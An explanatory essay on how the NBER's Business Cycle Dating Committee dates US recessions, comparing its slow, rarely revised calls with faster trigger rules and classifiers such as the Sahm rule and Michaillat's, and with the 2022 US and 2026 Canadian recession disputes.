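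The NBER committee was less strict in 2010 than in 2003. In July 2003 it said it had been important to wait until real GDP was substantially above its old peak. In September 2010 it named a trough, citing the length and strength of the recovery, even though the average of GDP and GDI was only 3.1 per cent above its low and still 1.3 per cent below its old peak. The 2003 standard would have delayed the announcement further. In the spring of 2010, an outsider could not have known which standard the committee would use.

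### Dates that have not changed since 1978

Waiting lets the committee announce dates that it does not have to withdraw. Frankel has written that plenty of other people already estimate in real time whether the economy is in recession, and that the committee's priority is "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive". None of the twelve dates in the table has changed since the committee announced it.

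This record could mean that the dates are accurate, or only that the committee is reluctant to reopen them. The record is good evidence that the recessions happened. Romer and Romer fitted a statistical model to revised figures for GDP, employment and unemployment, and the recessions it identified closely matched the NBER's. They expect that a full review of the dates since 1948 would probably not add or remove any recessions.

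The record is weaker evidence that the committee picked the right months. The 2001 peak is the best case for studying this, because the data behind it changed so much:

| Series | Peak, as known in November 2001 | As known in early 2004 | As known in August 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | March 2001 | February 2001 | February 2001 |
| Real personal income less transfers | Still rising | October 2000 | March 2001 |
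| Industrial production | September 2000 | June 2000 | June 2000 |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | August 2000 | June 2000 | September 2000 |
| Monthly GDP (Macroeconomic Advisers) | Not among the main series | February 2001 | May and August 2001 |

In the data available by early 2004, none of the five series peaked as late as March 2001. White House economists took the median peak, October 2000, as a sign that the recession had started earlier, and used the fourth quarter of 2000 as the start in their own analysis. A start date before January 2001 would also have let President George W. Bush, who took office that month, argue that the recession began under Bill Clinton.

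*Did recession begin in 2000?* (Gongloff, 2004) reported that the committee was discussing moving the recession's start to as early as November 2000, or making a smaller move to February 2001. The NBER's spokeswoman said the reason was a new set of monthly GDP estimates, not politics. Lakshman Achuthan of the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a private firm that also studies business cycles, urged the committee to be careful. He thought it had seemed to act more hastily since Geoffrey Moore, a senior member who had helped develop the NBER's dating method, died in 2000.

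The committee left the date at March 2001, and Econbrowser's figures from August 2006 suggest that this was reasonable. By then the peak in real income had moved back to March 2001, and monthly GDP had two peaks, both later than March. If the committee had moved the date to November 2000, it would have had good reason to move it again within three years. Some of the change in the income series may come from Econbrowser's own inflation adjustment. Payroll employment, one of the series the committee trusts most, still peaked in February.

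The NBER used to make corrections of about that size. Romer and Romer found that its researchers changed five interwar dates in revisions published by 1961, and four post-war dates in 1975. The 1975 review moved the 1957 peak from July to August, the 1960 peak from May to April, the 1969 peak from November to December, and the 1954 trough from August to May. Three of these four changes were by one month, the same as the gap between February and March 2001.

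Revised data, which the committee also considered as a reason to change a date in 2004, probably caused at least one of the earlier changes. Burns and Mitchell had dated the trough of the 1937–38 recession to May 1938, largely because three broad measures of the economy were lowest in that month. After the measures were revised, the lows fell partly or wholly in June or July, and the NBER moved the trough to June.

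The committee itself seems to have forgotten the NBER's earlier date changes. In April 2003 Hall and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the NBER had never changed a date. Their memo listed Victor Zarnowitz, who had co-written the 1975 account of the changes. In January 2004 the Associated Press reported the correct year of the last change (Crutsinger 2004), and the NBER now acknowledges the earlier revisions.

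Romer and Romer also used their slack definition to check modern dates, estimating the probability that the economy was in recession in each quarter. For the first two quarters of 2008, which the NBER counts as recession, the estimates were 21 per cent and 43 per cent. Other data, including GDI and employment, cast more doubt on the first quarter but supported the second. For the 1990 recession, the other data all pointed to a start one quarter earlier than the NBER's. For 2001, the model pointed to a later start, but the other data supported the committee's date. These disagreements suggest that some of the committee's peaks could be a quarter out, though they do not prove that it made mistakes, since part of the difference comes from the definition.

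The same paper claims that the NBER had not seriously considered revising its dates for more than 40 years. That is a little harsh, given the 2004 discussion of the March 2001 date and the April 2010 review of the December 2007 peak. But the committee published no explanation for keeping the March 2001 date, and its 2010 announcement gave no reasons for keeping December 2007. The NBER says it would change a date it concluded was incorrect, but has not said how strong the evidence would need to be.

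The practice probably changed in part because dates are now more public. Before 1978 a new date appeared in a book or article, sometimes with little explanation, and researchers could correct it in the next one. Since then the committee has announced each date formally and news organisations have reported it, so any correction would be a public admission of error. The committee's long wait makes errors less likely, but it probably also makes members less willing to reopen an announced date.

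## Rules and statistical models that signal a recession sooner

Governments, companies and households often have to act before the committee makes an announcement, so economists have looked for faster methods. Some have proposed trigger rules, which signal a recession when a published number crosses a preset threshold. Others estimate the probability that the economy is in recession. Many of these methods would have signalled past recessions several months before the committee announced them, but several also signalled one in 2024 that the committee never declared.

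### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known trigger rule in 2019, in a chapter of *Recession Ready*, a Brookings Institution book about fiscal policy. Under her proposal, direct payments to individuals would start automatically once unemployment had risen enough, so that they would not depend on Congress agreeing that a recession had begun.

Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, sets out the rule. Take the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, subtract the lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months, and signal a recession if the difference is at least 0.50 percentage points. With u(t) as the unemployment rate in month t:

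ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] ÷ 3

Signal if ū(t) − min{ū(t−1), …, ū(t−12)} ≥ 0.50

Averaging over three months reduces the noise in the monthly survey. Because the rule compares this average with its recent low, it responds to changes in unemployment, not its level, and can signal a recession even when few people are out of work. A rise from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent counts the same as a rise from 7.0 to 7.5 per cent.

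The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the unemployment rate in the first week of the following month and usually revises it very little, so the rule has an advantage over anything that relies on GDP. In a comparison by Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, the rule signaled recessions an average of 2.7 months after they began, and 7 months after at the latest. The committee takes an average of 6.3 months, counted from the first month of the recession instead of the peak.

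The rule gave a signal on 2 August 2024, when the BLS published an unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent for July. The rate had been 4.0 per cent in May and 4.1 per cent in June, so the three-month average was 4.13 per cent. The lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months was 3.6 per cent, in the summer of 2023. The difference of 0.53 points was just above the threshold.

Sahm said at the time that she did not think the United States was in a recession but thought it was moving towards one. The labour force was growing quickly, partly because of immigration, and unemployment can rise when more people look for work even if employers are not cutting jobs.

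The committee has not declared a recession for that period. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, the October 2026 version of the same paper, Michaillat (2025) describes a labour market that cooled a great deal without becoming weak. There were about two vacancies per jobseeker in 2022 and about one in 2024, a level he considers full employment. The signal had some basis, since industrial production fell for several months in late 2023 and again in the second half of 2024. But if Congress had adopted automatic payments with this trigger, the government would have started sending money when the economy did not need it.

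A different threshold would not have fixed the rule. Michaillat tried 4,356 ways of smoothing and scaling the unemployment rate, and none detected all 15 US recessions since 1929 at the right time without a false alarm.

### Hamilton's two regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model in which each quarter's GDP growth comes from one of two regimes. Each regime has its own average growth rate, and growth varies randomly around that average. Nobody can observe which regime the economy is in. The probability that the economy switches regimes from one quarter to the next depends only on its current regime. Statisticians call this a Markov process, so economists call the model a Markov-switching model.

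The economist gives the model a series of growth rates, and a computer estimates the two averages and the two switching probabilities that best fit it. Romer and Romer did this with US GDP from 1947 to 2019:

| | Low-growth regime | High-growth regime |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, annual rate | −1.6% | 3.9% |
| Standard error of that average | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Share of the time | 14% | 86% |
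| Average length of a spell | 3.3 quarters | About 20 quarters |
| Chance of leaving in any quarter | About 30% | About 5% |

The last row and the length of the high-growth spells follow from the other figures. Low-growth spells last 3.3 quarters on average, so each has a chance of about 1 in 3.3, or 30 per cent, of ending in any given quarter. For the economy to spend only 14 per cent of its time in low-growth spells, high-growth spells must last about 20 quarters on average.

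These lengths, about 10 months and about 5 years, are very close to the NBER's post-war averages, even though the model did not use the NBER's dates.

Hamilton's method does not require the regimes to look like recessions and expansions. It could have found one regime with growth slightly above normal and another with growth slightly below, and the economy could have spent half its time in each and switched often. Instead it found a rare regime in which output shrinks. The estimated probability of being in that regime is usually close to 0 or 1, so few quarters are ambiguous. Romer and Romer take these results as evidence that recessions are a real feature of the economy and not an arbitrary label.

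Fitting a two-regime model to any data will produce two regimes, so the evidence that they are real is how much they differ. When the model is fitted to GDP alone, the regimes clearly differ, but average growth in the low regime has a standard error of 1.1 points and could plausibly be slightly above zero. Romer and Romer's case is stronger because they got the same pattern when they fitted the model to employment and to unemployment separately, and averaging the three results improved the match with the NBER's recessions.

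### Estimates made with hindsight

Romer and Romer's probability for each quarter uses the whole sample, including later data that nobody had at the time.

Suppose the economy was certainly in the high regime last quarter and had a 5 per cent chance of switching to the low regime this quarter. If growth this quarter is so weak that it is ten times as likely in the low regime as in the high one, the probability that a recession has begun rises to about 34 per cent. If the next quarter is equally weak, the probability for that quarter rises to about 79 per cent, and the estimate for the first weak quarter goes up to about 73 per cent. A chart of the final estimates would therefore show 73 per cent for a quarter in which policymakers had an estimate of only 34 per cent.

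Revisions add to the problem, because the policymaker also has to use early figures that may be wrong.

The 2007–09 recession was a hard test for real-time methods, and Michaillat recounts the results from Hamilton's 2011 review, *Calling Recessions in Real Time*. Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger had published a Markov-switching model that combined four monthly indicators. It signalled the recession in January 2009, a year after the recession began and a month after the committee announced it. Chauvet and Hamilton's Markov-switching model of GDP was equally late.

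Other methods did no better. In April 2007, Jonathan Wright's model, based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, put the probability of recession at 50 per cent. By 20 August 2008, almost eight months into the recession, the probability had fallen to 0.1 per cent. That month Edward Leamer published a working paper with threshold rules for employment, industrial production and unemployment. He concluded from data up to June that there was no recession, and mocked Warren Buffett and others who thought there was.

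This was only one recession, but it was the first since these economists published their methods, so they could not have used it to design them. Hamilton's model had identified earlier recessions well in the full data, but the models based on it were slower than the committee to identify this one.

### Michaillat's classifiers

Michaillat, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wanted to avoid two problems that Hamilton had described. Economists used data that statisticians would later revise, and they chose models for how well those models fitted the past. To avoid the first problem, he used only the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate, which statistical agencies revise little.

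In a recession unemployment rises and vacancies fall. The two figures come from separate surveys, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Michaillat and Saez had already used this in their Michez rule, which takes the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies, so one noisy series cannot produce a signal alone. In their comparison with the Sahm rule, the Michez rule detected recessions an average of 1.2 months after they began, and 3 months at the latest.

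Michaillat then had a computer search for better versions. The July 2025 version of his paper did this in four steps:

1. Smooth the two series in many ways, measure how far each has moved from its recent high or low, and combine them. This produced 69,212 indicators.
2. Pair each indicator with thousands of possible thresholds. An indicator with a threshold is a classifier, which sorts months into recession and expansion. Keep only the classifiers that gave exactly 15 signals between April 1929 and December 2021, the number of recessions on the NBER's list. This left 2,343,752.
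3. Measure how late each classifier was on average, and how much its lateness varied from one recession to the next. Keep those that no other classifier beat on both measures, and of these only the ones whose lateness had a standard deviation below three months. This left seven.
4. Turn each classifier's signal into a probability that a recession has begun, using its past errors, and average the seven probabilities.

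The seven classifiers detected recessions an average of 2.2 months after they began, with a standard deviation of 1.9 months. To check whether the search was only finding patterns in noise, Michaillat applied it to 15 events unrelated to the economy, the deaths of US first ladies between 1929 and 2021. The signals missed those dates by decades. This is good evidence that the classifiers detect real patterns, but it does not show that they can distinguish a recession from a milder slowdown.

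For May 2025 the seven classifiers gave a 71 per cent probability that the United States was in recession. Michaillat repeated the search using only data up to earlier dates, and got very different answers for the same month:

| Data used to choose the classifiers | Recessions in those data | Classifiers chosen | Probability of recession in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–2021 | 15 | 7 | 71% |
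| 1929–2004 | 13 | 12 | 58% |
| 1929–1984 | 11 | 6 | 83% |
| 1929–1964 | 7 | 8 | 25% |

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each is close to the share of classifiers that had given a signal. By 2025 most of those classifiers had given their signal long before, so each counted as nearly certain, while those that had given no signal counted as zero. Michaillat explains the 71 per cent as five classifiers out of seven, and the other figures match seven out of twelve, five out of six and two out of eight.

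The classifiers' past performance was also no help in deciding which answer to believe. Every classifier chosen with data up to 2004, 1984 or 1964 had detected all later recessions up to 2021 without a false alarm. They disagreed only about the one episode whose outcome nobody knew yet. When Michaillat used data only up to 1955, which contained five recessions, the method broke down. Just two of the 15 classifiers it chose detected all ten later recessions, and some missed as many as seven.

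Michaillat wrote in July 2025 that if there turned out to have been no recession, labour market data were a less reliable guide than the record up to 2021 had suggested. The October 2026 version, which has a new design, treats 2023–24 as a slowdown and not a recession. It gives a recession probability of 0 per cent for every month since December 2020, including August 2026. The 2023–24 result is not evidence of the method's accuracy, because Michaillat had added the slowdown to the data and rejected every classifier that mistook it for a recession.

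### Repeating the committee's job since 1978

The more useful part of the October 2026 version is a simulation of how the method would have done if it had started when the committee did. At each stage the computer chose classifiers using only the years before the next recession, then tested them on that recession. Each classifier now had two thresholds. The probability of recession rose above zero when the indicator passed the lower threshold and reached 100 per cent at the upper one. Michaillat calls passing the lower threshold an early warning.

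| Recession began | Early warning | Probability reached 100% | Committee's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
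| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| No recession | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

The early warnings came 5.2 months before the committee's announcements on average, but some were weak. In February 1980 the probability of recession was 7 per cent, which few governments would act on. Waiting for certainty removes little of the committee's delay. On average, the formula reached certainty 4.8 months after a recession started, only a month and a half before the committee's announcement. For the 1981–82 recession, the committee made its announcement five months before the formula reached certainty.

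The early warning for 2008 was a success. It came months before the committee's announcement, while Leamer and others still saw no recession. But the same classifier, unchanged since 1995, also reached 100 per cent in July 2024.

Michaillat compared 34 ways of choosing among classifiers with equally good records. The seven that favored classifiers with the earliest past warnings ranked last, mainly because they responded so strongly to the 2023–24 slowdown. The best method was to choose the classifier that had reached certainty soonest. This matters for trigger rules because their designers usually advertise how early a rule would have detected past recessions.

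The current classifier separates slowdowns from recessions by a narrow margin. Its indicator reached 0.47 percentage points during the 2023–24 slowdown and 0.53 during the mildest recession in the data, so the gap is now 0.06 points.

The simulation also had advantages that a real forecaster would not. Michaillat acknowledges that he knew the full history when he designed it. It uses today's versions of the series, and the vacancy figures for 1951 to 2000 come from an index that another economist published in 2010, which a forecaster in 1981 would not have had.

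### First estimates of GDP

Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, tested whether a similar method would work with the figures available at the time. They took the first published estimate of each quarter's GDP from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia archive that preserves every published version of the data. Following Michaillat's July 2025 procedure, they generated thousands of indicators, kept the classifiers that matched the NBER's list, and selected the most consistent.

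Two classifiers remained. One signals a recession when smoothed GDP falls by about 0.15 per cent from the quarter before. Together they detected all 12 recessions between 1947 and 2021, on average 3.04 months after each began. Their estimated probability of a recession stayed practically zero throughout 2022–25, so they avoided the false alarm of 2024 and gave no signal in 2022, when people argued over whether two quarters of falling GDP amounted to a recession.

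Sikand and Zhang conclude that first estimates of GDP can stand in for a committee, especially in countries that do not have one. Their tests on later data support this less well than the headline figure does. Classifiers chosen with data up to 2014 detected the 2020 recession a month after it began, with no false alarms, but that recession was the easiest to detect because unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 per cent in two months. When they used data only up to 2004, they obtained a single classifier, which gave four false alarms between 2005 and 2025 and on average signalled recessions more than five months before they started. They stopped the tests at that cutoff.

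They also compare their delay of 3.04 months with 1.2 months for Michaillat's group of classifiers. The July 2025 version of his paper gives 2.2 months, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than they suggest.

### Speed, false alarms and missed recessions

The table compares these methods with the committee. Delays run from the first month of a recession.

| Method | Recessions used | Average delay | False alarms | Missed recessions |
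|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | 6 since 1978 | 6.3 months | None, by definition | None, by definition |
| Sahm rule | Past recessions it was designed to match | 2.7 months | 2024 signal; unreliable before 1960 | None since 1960 |
| Michez rule | Past recessions it was designed to match | 1.2 months | 2023–24 slowdown | None |
| Chauvet and Piger's Markov-switching model | 2008–09 only | 12 months | Not tested | None |
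| Michaillat, July 2025 | 15 it was designed to match, 1929–2021 | 2.2 months | None up to 2021; 71% probability in May 2025 | None |
| Michaillat, simulation since 1978 | 6 later than the data used | 1.2 months to a warning, 4.8 to certainty | 2023–24 slowdown | None |
| Sikand and Zhang | 12 they were designed to match, 1947–2021 | 3.0 months | None, but four when using data up to 2004 | None |

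Most of the zeros in the last column are weak evidence of future accuracy, because Michaillat, and Sikand and Zhang, discarded every classifier that missed a recession. The simulation since 1978 and the 2008 result for Chauvet and Piger's model are fairer tests, because the recessions came after the data used to build the method. On that evidence, a good formula gives a useful warning a few months before the committee's announcement, but gives certainty only slightly before it.

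### Testing fast methods against the committee's dates

The NBER's slower dating makes it possible to test these faster methods. Each delay in the table is the gap between a signal and a date the NBER chose, and a signal counts as a false alarm if no NBER recession matches it. Hamilton's model estimates its regimes without the NBER's dates, but Romer and Romer still judged the result by comparing it with the NBER's recessions.

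It also means that the fast methods cannot be corrected after a mistake until the committee has had time to act. In July 2025, Michaillat ended his training data at December 2021 because it was too early to say whether there had been a recession since then. The committee never announces that a recession has not happened, so he could not treat the 2024 signal as an error until enough time had passed without an announcement. It has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, so two years without an announcement is good evidence that there was no recession.

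Errors in the committee's dates also affect the comparison. If the 1990 recession began a quarter before the NBER's date, as some of Romer and Romer's data suggested, then Michaillat's August 1990 warning was about three months late, though his results count it as immediate. Differences of a month or two between the methods are therefore smaller than the uncertainty about some of the dates. A method chosen because it agrees with the NBER's dates also can't provide independent evidence that those dates are right. Michaillat points out that his procedure would work with any list of recessions, including one based on Romer and Romer's slack definition, though it might choose different classifiers.

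Recession rules can be tested on only 15 US recessions since 1929, and one slowdown that was not a recession eliminated about a third of the classifiers that had matched all 15. Someone who proposed a trigger rule for AI R&D acceleration would have no list of past accelerations to test it on, so they could not estimate how late its signal would come or how often it would give a false alarm.

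## Why a body without legal power is believed

No law requires it, but economists who design faster recession signals test them against the committee's dates, and many graphing programs shade the same months in grey. The NBER published dates for 32 years before a government department began to reprint them, and for almost 50 before the NBER set up a committee to choose them.

### How the dates became the standard

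Wesley Mitchell, a founder of the NBER and its first research director, wanted dates for his own research, because he had to know when recessions had happened before he could study how prices or production behave in them. The NBER published the first list of months on 1 March 1929, in an unsigned article in its newsletter. Later that year Mitchell extended the list to 1927 in a book that the NBER produced with a presidential conference on unemployment.

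Researchers adopted the list because they could use it straight away, not because it was precise. Romer and Romer quote Burns and Mitchell's 1946 admission that most of the dates were "originally fixed in something of a hurry". Burns and Mitchell's *Measuring Business Cycles* still became a standard reference, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz organised much of their *Monetary History of the United States* (1963) around the dates.

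In 1961 the Commerce Department launched a monthly publication, *Business Cycle Developments*, that printed the NBER's dates. The NBER says the department did so "without endorsing them", while Romer and Romer think it treated the dates as "essentially official". Both descriptions fit, because the department did not vouch for the dates but printed no others, and it kept printing them in later publications. The US government still has no chronology of its own.

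Until 1978 a few NBER researchers made the decisions. Time wrote in late 2007 that Geoffrey Moore, who had joined the staff in 1939, had made them almost alone. That probably overstates his role, since Solomon Fabricant wrote the analysis of the 1969 recession and Victor Zarnowitz directed the review that changed four dates in 1975. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein, who became president of the NBER in 1977, thought a committee should do the work, and he appointed business cycle specialists and the heads of some of the NBER's research programmes to it. Moore and Zarnowitz kept a role until the early 2000s, which linked the new committee to the people who had set the older dates.

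The committee made all twelve of its announcements during Robert Hall's 46 years as chair. Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024, and the committee has made no announcements since, so nobody can yet tell how much of its reputation depended on Hall.

### Appointments and legal standing

The president of the NBER appoints the committee's members after consulting its chair and the chair of the NBER's board. The president also appoints the committee's chair, with the approval of the board's executive committee. No elected official can vote on or veto these appointments.

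A declaration has very few official consequences. Government publications can add the month of the new peak or trough to their tables, but the NBER's account of its procedure mentions no payment, tax change or emergency power that depends on the committee. When Claudia Sahm designed automatic payments for recessions, she tied them to the unemployment rate.

The committee's lack of legal power probably protects it. If a declaration released billions of dollars in aid, state governments and companies would have a reason to lobby the members, and the members would have to think about who would gain from each month they might choose. As it is, a declaration mainly affects who gets political credit or blame.

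### The argument for a single arbiter

Romer and Romer give three reasons for letting one body choose the dates. It prevents confusion, because two economists who compare "the last recession" with earlier ones are talking about the same months. It stops people from picking dates that advance their own agendas. It also leaves the decision to specialists who weigh the evidence carefully.

The second reason mattered in 2004, when White House economists put the start of the 2001 recession before President Bush took office. Without an accepted list, each party could have picked the start date that let it blame the other. Romer and Romer knew of no alternative set of modern US dates that attracted significant attention.

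Both of them sat on the committee when they made this argument, so they were defending their own institution. But people with no such tie, and with very different politics, have said similar things. *Recessions and Human Misery* (2012), an article in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, called it a major gain for all economists to use the same dates. Tyler Goodspeed, an acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in Donald Trump's first term, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Are we headed toward recession?* (2026) that he adheres to the NBER's definition.

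The *Monthly Review* article also pointed out that the dates mark the high and low points of business activity, so someone who wants to know how much misery a recession caused needs different dates. An agreed list can discourage people from asking whether the dates suit their question.

The three reasons also depend to different degrees on how well the arbiter does its work. Even a bad list of dates prevents confusion if people agree to use it. Leaving specialists to weigh the evidence helps only if they do it well, and Romer and Romer say the dates must be consistent over time and rest on clear criteria. In their own paper, they found the definition vague and the dates before the Depression not remotely comparable with the modern ones. By that standard, the case for having one arbiter is stronger than the case for this arbiter's methods.

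### The US dispute of 2022

According to the figures available at the time, US GDP fell in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Many people therefore said a recession had begun under President Joe Biden. FA Magazine predicted that the committee would face harsh criticism if it did not declare one quickly.

The committee never did, so people on both sides could only interpret its silence. Some former members gave their views. Jeffrey Frankel, who had left the committee in 2019, published an article in June 2022 titled "No, the US is Not in Recession". Later that month he argued that the second-quarter GDP figure, due on 28 July, would not change this (listed among his writings in Frankel, *Business Cycle Dating Committee*).

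A column from the time, FA Magazine's *Blame History Not Biden for Making Recession Calls So Hard*, dismissed the idea that the administration and the media had plotted to avoid the word "recession". But it called the reluctance to declare one "kind of confusing and possibly unnecessary", and quoted Romer and Romer on how closely a purely statistical method matches the NBER's recessions. On that evidence, a formula could have given the public an answer while the committee was silent.

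No rival date replaced the committee's own in 2022, but this was a fairly easy test because plentiful jobs gave little support to the claim of a recession. A harder test would be a year in which GDP fell, unemployment rose modestly and the committee still said nothing.

### The Canadian dispute of 2026

Canada has a similar body, the Business Cycle Council of the C.D. Howe Institute, a private research organisation in Toronto. In June 2026 the council had to rule in public during a political argument, which the US committee had avoided doing in 2022.

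The argument began on 29 May with Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, first quarter 2026* (2026). The agency described GDP as unchanged in the first quarter, after a 0.2 per cent fall in the last quarter of 2025. But before rounding, GDP had fallen by 0.04 per cent, its second quarterly fall in a row. The opposition Conservatives blamed the Liberal government for a "full-blown recession". The prime minister, Mark Carney, replied that growth would be uneven while Canada reduced its reliance on the United States, according to Lord (2026), in *Too soon to call recession, rules Canadian authority on economic downturns*.

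The council published its answer a week later, in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Too Early to Call a Recession* (2026). It defines a recession as a pronounced, persistent and pervasive decline in economic activity, and it went through the evidence on each point. GDP had fallen by 0.28 per cent over the two quarters, far less than in any recession the council recognises:

| Episode in Canada | Cumulative fall in real GDP |
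|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 1.1% |
| 1981–82 | 5.3% |
| 1990–92 | 3.4% |
| 2008–09 | 4.4% |
| 2020 | 12.7% |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 (no recession called) | 0.28% |

The decline was not persistent either. Under the council's guidelines, a small quarterly drop counts only if the neighbouring quarters are also weak, and GDP had grown by 0.47 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The decline was also not pervasive, because output rose in more than half of all sectors in each of the first three months of 2026. Unemployment fell from 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The council added that Statistics Canada's revisions to GDP growth had averaged 0.14 percentage points in recent years, more than three times the size of the first-quarter fall.

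This did not end the argument. In July Michael Chong, the Conservatives' new finance critic, said that a recession had often meant two consecutive quarters of negative growth and that "on that definition, Canada is in a recession". Econbrowser's *Beware the Revisions, Canadian Tory Edition* (2026) quotes him. Chong used a definition that the council had rejected a month earlier, and he did not need to challenge its evidence. The council could rule on whether the facts fitted its definition, but it could not make politicians use that definition.

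The two-quarter rule was an attempt to put the NBER's definition into numbers. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Don't Be Too Quick to Call a Recession* quotes the original proposal, which listed two quarters of falling output alongside several stricter tests. People remembered the two-quarter test, which was the easiest to apply. One of the stricter tests required output to fall by 1.5 per cent, and another required unemployment to rise by two points to at least 6 per cent. Canada met neither in early 2026.

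On 28 August Statistics Canada revised its first-quarter GDP figure from a tiny fall to a rise of 0.1 per cent, so there were no longer two falling quarters. CityNews' *Economy grew 3.3% annualized in Q2 as Q1 figures revised higher* (2026) reported that talk of a recession might have been overblown. GDP then grew by 0.5 per cent in the third quarter, and the agency raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent, according to Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026* (2026).

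The revision confirmed the council's warning, but the council's ruling didn't depend on the revision. Even if the 0.04 per cent fall had survived, the decline would have been about a quarter of the size of Canada's mildest recession, and unemployment was falling. The revision undercut Chong's claim more than the council had, because it removed the second quarter of decline he relied on.

### Other ways to choose dates

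The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of mostly European economists, dates euro area recessions together with the Euro Area Business Cycle Network. Their committee, like the Canadian council, also explains decisions not to name a date. Such an explanation would have been useful in the United States in 2022. The NBER's committee published one in April 2010 but does not do so routinely.

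Explaining every refusal invites journalists and politicians to ask for a ruling whenever GDP dips. The C.D. Howe council has had to explain itself more than once, including in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Canadian Economy Contracts, But Does Not Meet Recession Definition*. Each such statement also risks a public mistake because the figures can still be revised, a risk the US committee avoids by waiting.

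In Japan a government department, the Cabinet Office, chooses the business cycle dates. A list of dating bodies on Econbrowser also classes the German Council of Economic Experts as a government source. In France and Spain, the national economics associations choose the dates. The United Kingdom has one chronology from a research institute and another, based on GDP, from the government's statistics office, so the dates of a British recession can depend on which one a researcher uses.

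These arrangements suggest that a dating body does not have to be private. But a government that dates its own recessions has an interest in the answer, and outsiders have to trust its officials to ignore that interest. People use the Cabinet Office's dates, but this alone does not show whether they would still accept them during a dispute between parties like the one in Canada.

The Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI), a private forecasting firm in New York, is the organization most closely related to the NBER's committee. Moore founded it after leaving the NBER, and it roughly follows the method he helped develop there. In late 2007 *Time* called ECRI the most reliable and timely source on whether a recession had begun. ECRI's managing director, Lakshman Achuthan, said "not yet" at the time, though he saw warning signs. The committee later dated the peak to December, so by its dating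 he was right.

ECRI's next big call was wrong. In September 2011 it announced that the United States was tipping into a new recession, but the NBER's list has no peak between December 2007 and February 2020. ECRI sells early warnings, so it could not wait a year for clearer evidence, as the committee can. Its historical dates still kept their standing, apparently because researchers judged them separately from its predictions. Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes Econbrowser, used the dates in a 2024 paper with Laurent Ferrara. According to Chinn, ECRI has not declared a turning point since the end of the pandemic recessions.

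### Criticisms of the committee

According to *FA Magazine*, the committee does not announce its meetings beforehand and usually does not disclose them afterwards unless it has made a formal decision. Hall told *Time* that the process begins with emails, and that members usually hold a conference call only once they are convinced that a turning point has occurred, to discuss when it happened. He said that the financial press usually attacks the committee for being slow for about six months before it acts.

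The committee publishes its decision and a short explanation, but no minutes, votes or dissents. When members disagreed about employment in 2003, the public learned of it from a newspaper. Secrecy may let members change their minds without embarrassment. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a decision was close, which researchers would want to know before relying on the month the committee chose.

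Membership is narrow too. In mid-2022 the committee had eight members, six men and two women, and Frankel has described its membership as a mix of people with political experience and "Ivory Tower eggheads". The Canadian council's wider membership includes the chief economists of two banks, a former chief analyst at Statistics Canada and the founder of a consulting firm, as well as academics. They take part in a personal capacity, but banks have a financial stake in how the economy does, so a wider membership can weaken the appearance of independence.

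The committee does not publish even approximate weights for its series, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether members apply their judgement consistently or choose the series that support a view they already hold. Outsiders could not have predicted its shift towards output in 2003.

The Canadian council does not publish weights either, but its criteria are more specific. It requires at least one quarter of falling activity, and a small drop must come with weakness in the surrounding quarters. These criteria are close to the approximate guidance that Romer and Romer want from the NBER. They didn't persuade the Conservatives, so clearer criteria may help researchers more than they help a body's standing in a political argument.

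### Which sources of trust are essential

People might believe the committee because it is independent, its members are experts, anyone can check the data, its record is good, or little depends on what it says. In the United States these conditions usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate, though the disputes and the foreign examples help a little.

A committee can be independent even if its members have worked in politics. Feldstein advised Ronald Reagan, and other members have worked for George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Frankel, who served on the committee between 1993 and 2019, said that politics never came up. He is an insider, but the members' conduct supports his account. Frankel left for several years to work for Bill Clinton, and Christina Romer resigned shortly before she became Obama's chief economic adviser. The NBER also refuses to time its announcements around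 elections, arguing that a delay would help one side. The committee declared the 2020 recession five months before a presidential election and announced the end of the previous recession six weeks before the 2010 midterms. If the committee lost this separation from whoever is in power, its credibility would probably be seriously damaged, because a party hurt by a date would have an easy reason to reject it.

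Expertise matters less for spotting a recession than for dating one. Goodspeed thinks someone with only a graph of the unemployment rate could pick out past recessions fairly well, and Romer and Romer say much the same. A committee of competent non-economists could probably have recognised the recessions of 2008 and 2020, but it would have struggled to choose between September and November 2001 as the month of a trough, or to explain its choice. Most of the public has no interest in that choice, so the experts' skill mainly earns the trust of other economists, whose use of the dates then leads others to trust them.

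A new body can start without a long record, as the NBER did in 1929, but it may then wait decades for recognition. The committee's record also owes much to its caution. ECRI took more risks and has a more mixed reputation.

Low stakes seem much harder for such a body to do without. By the time the US committee announces a turning point, most people already agree that the economy has turned, so the announcement rarely forces anyone to abandon a position. In June 2026 the C.D. Howe council had respected economists, a published method and good evidence, but it ruled while the outcome still mattered to both parties, and a leading politician ignored the ruling within weeks.

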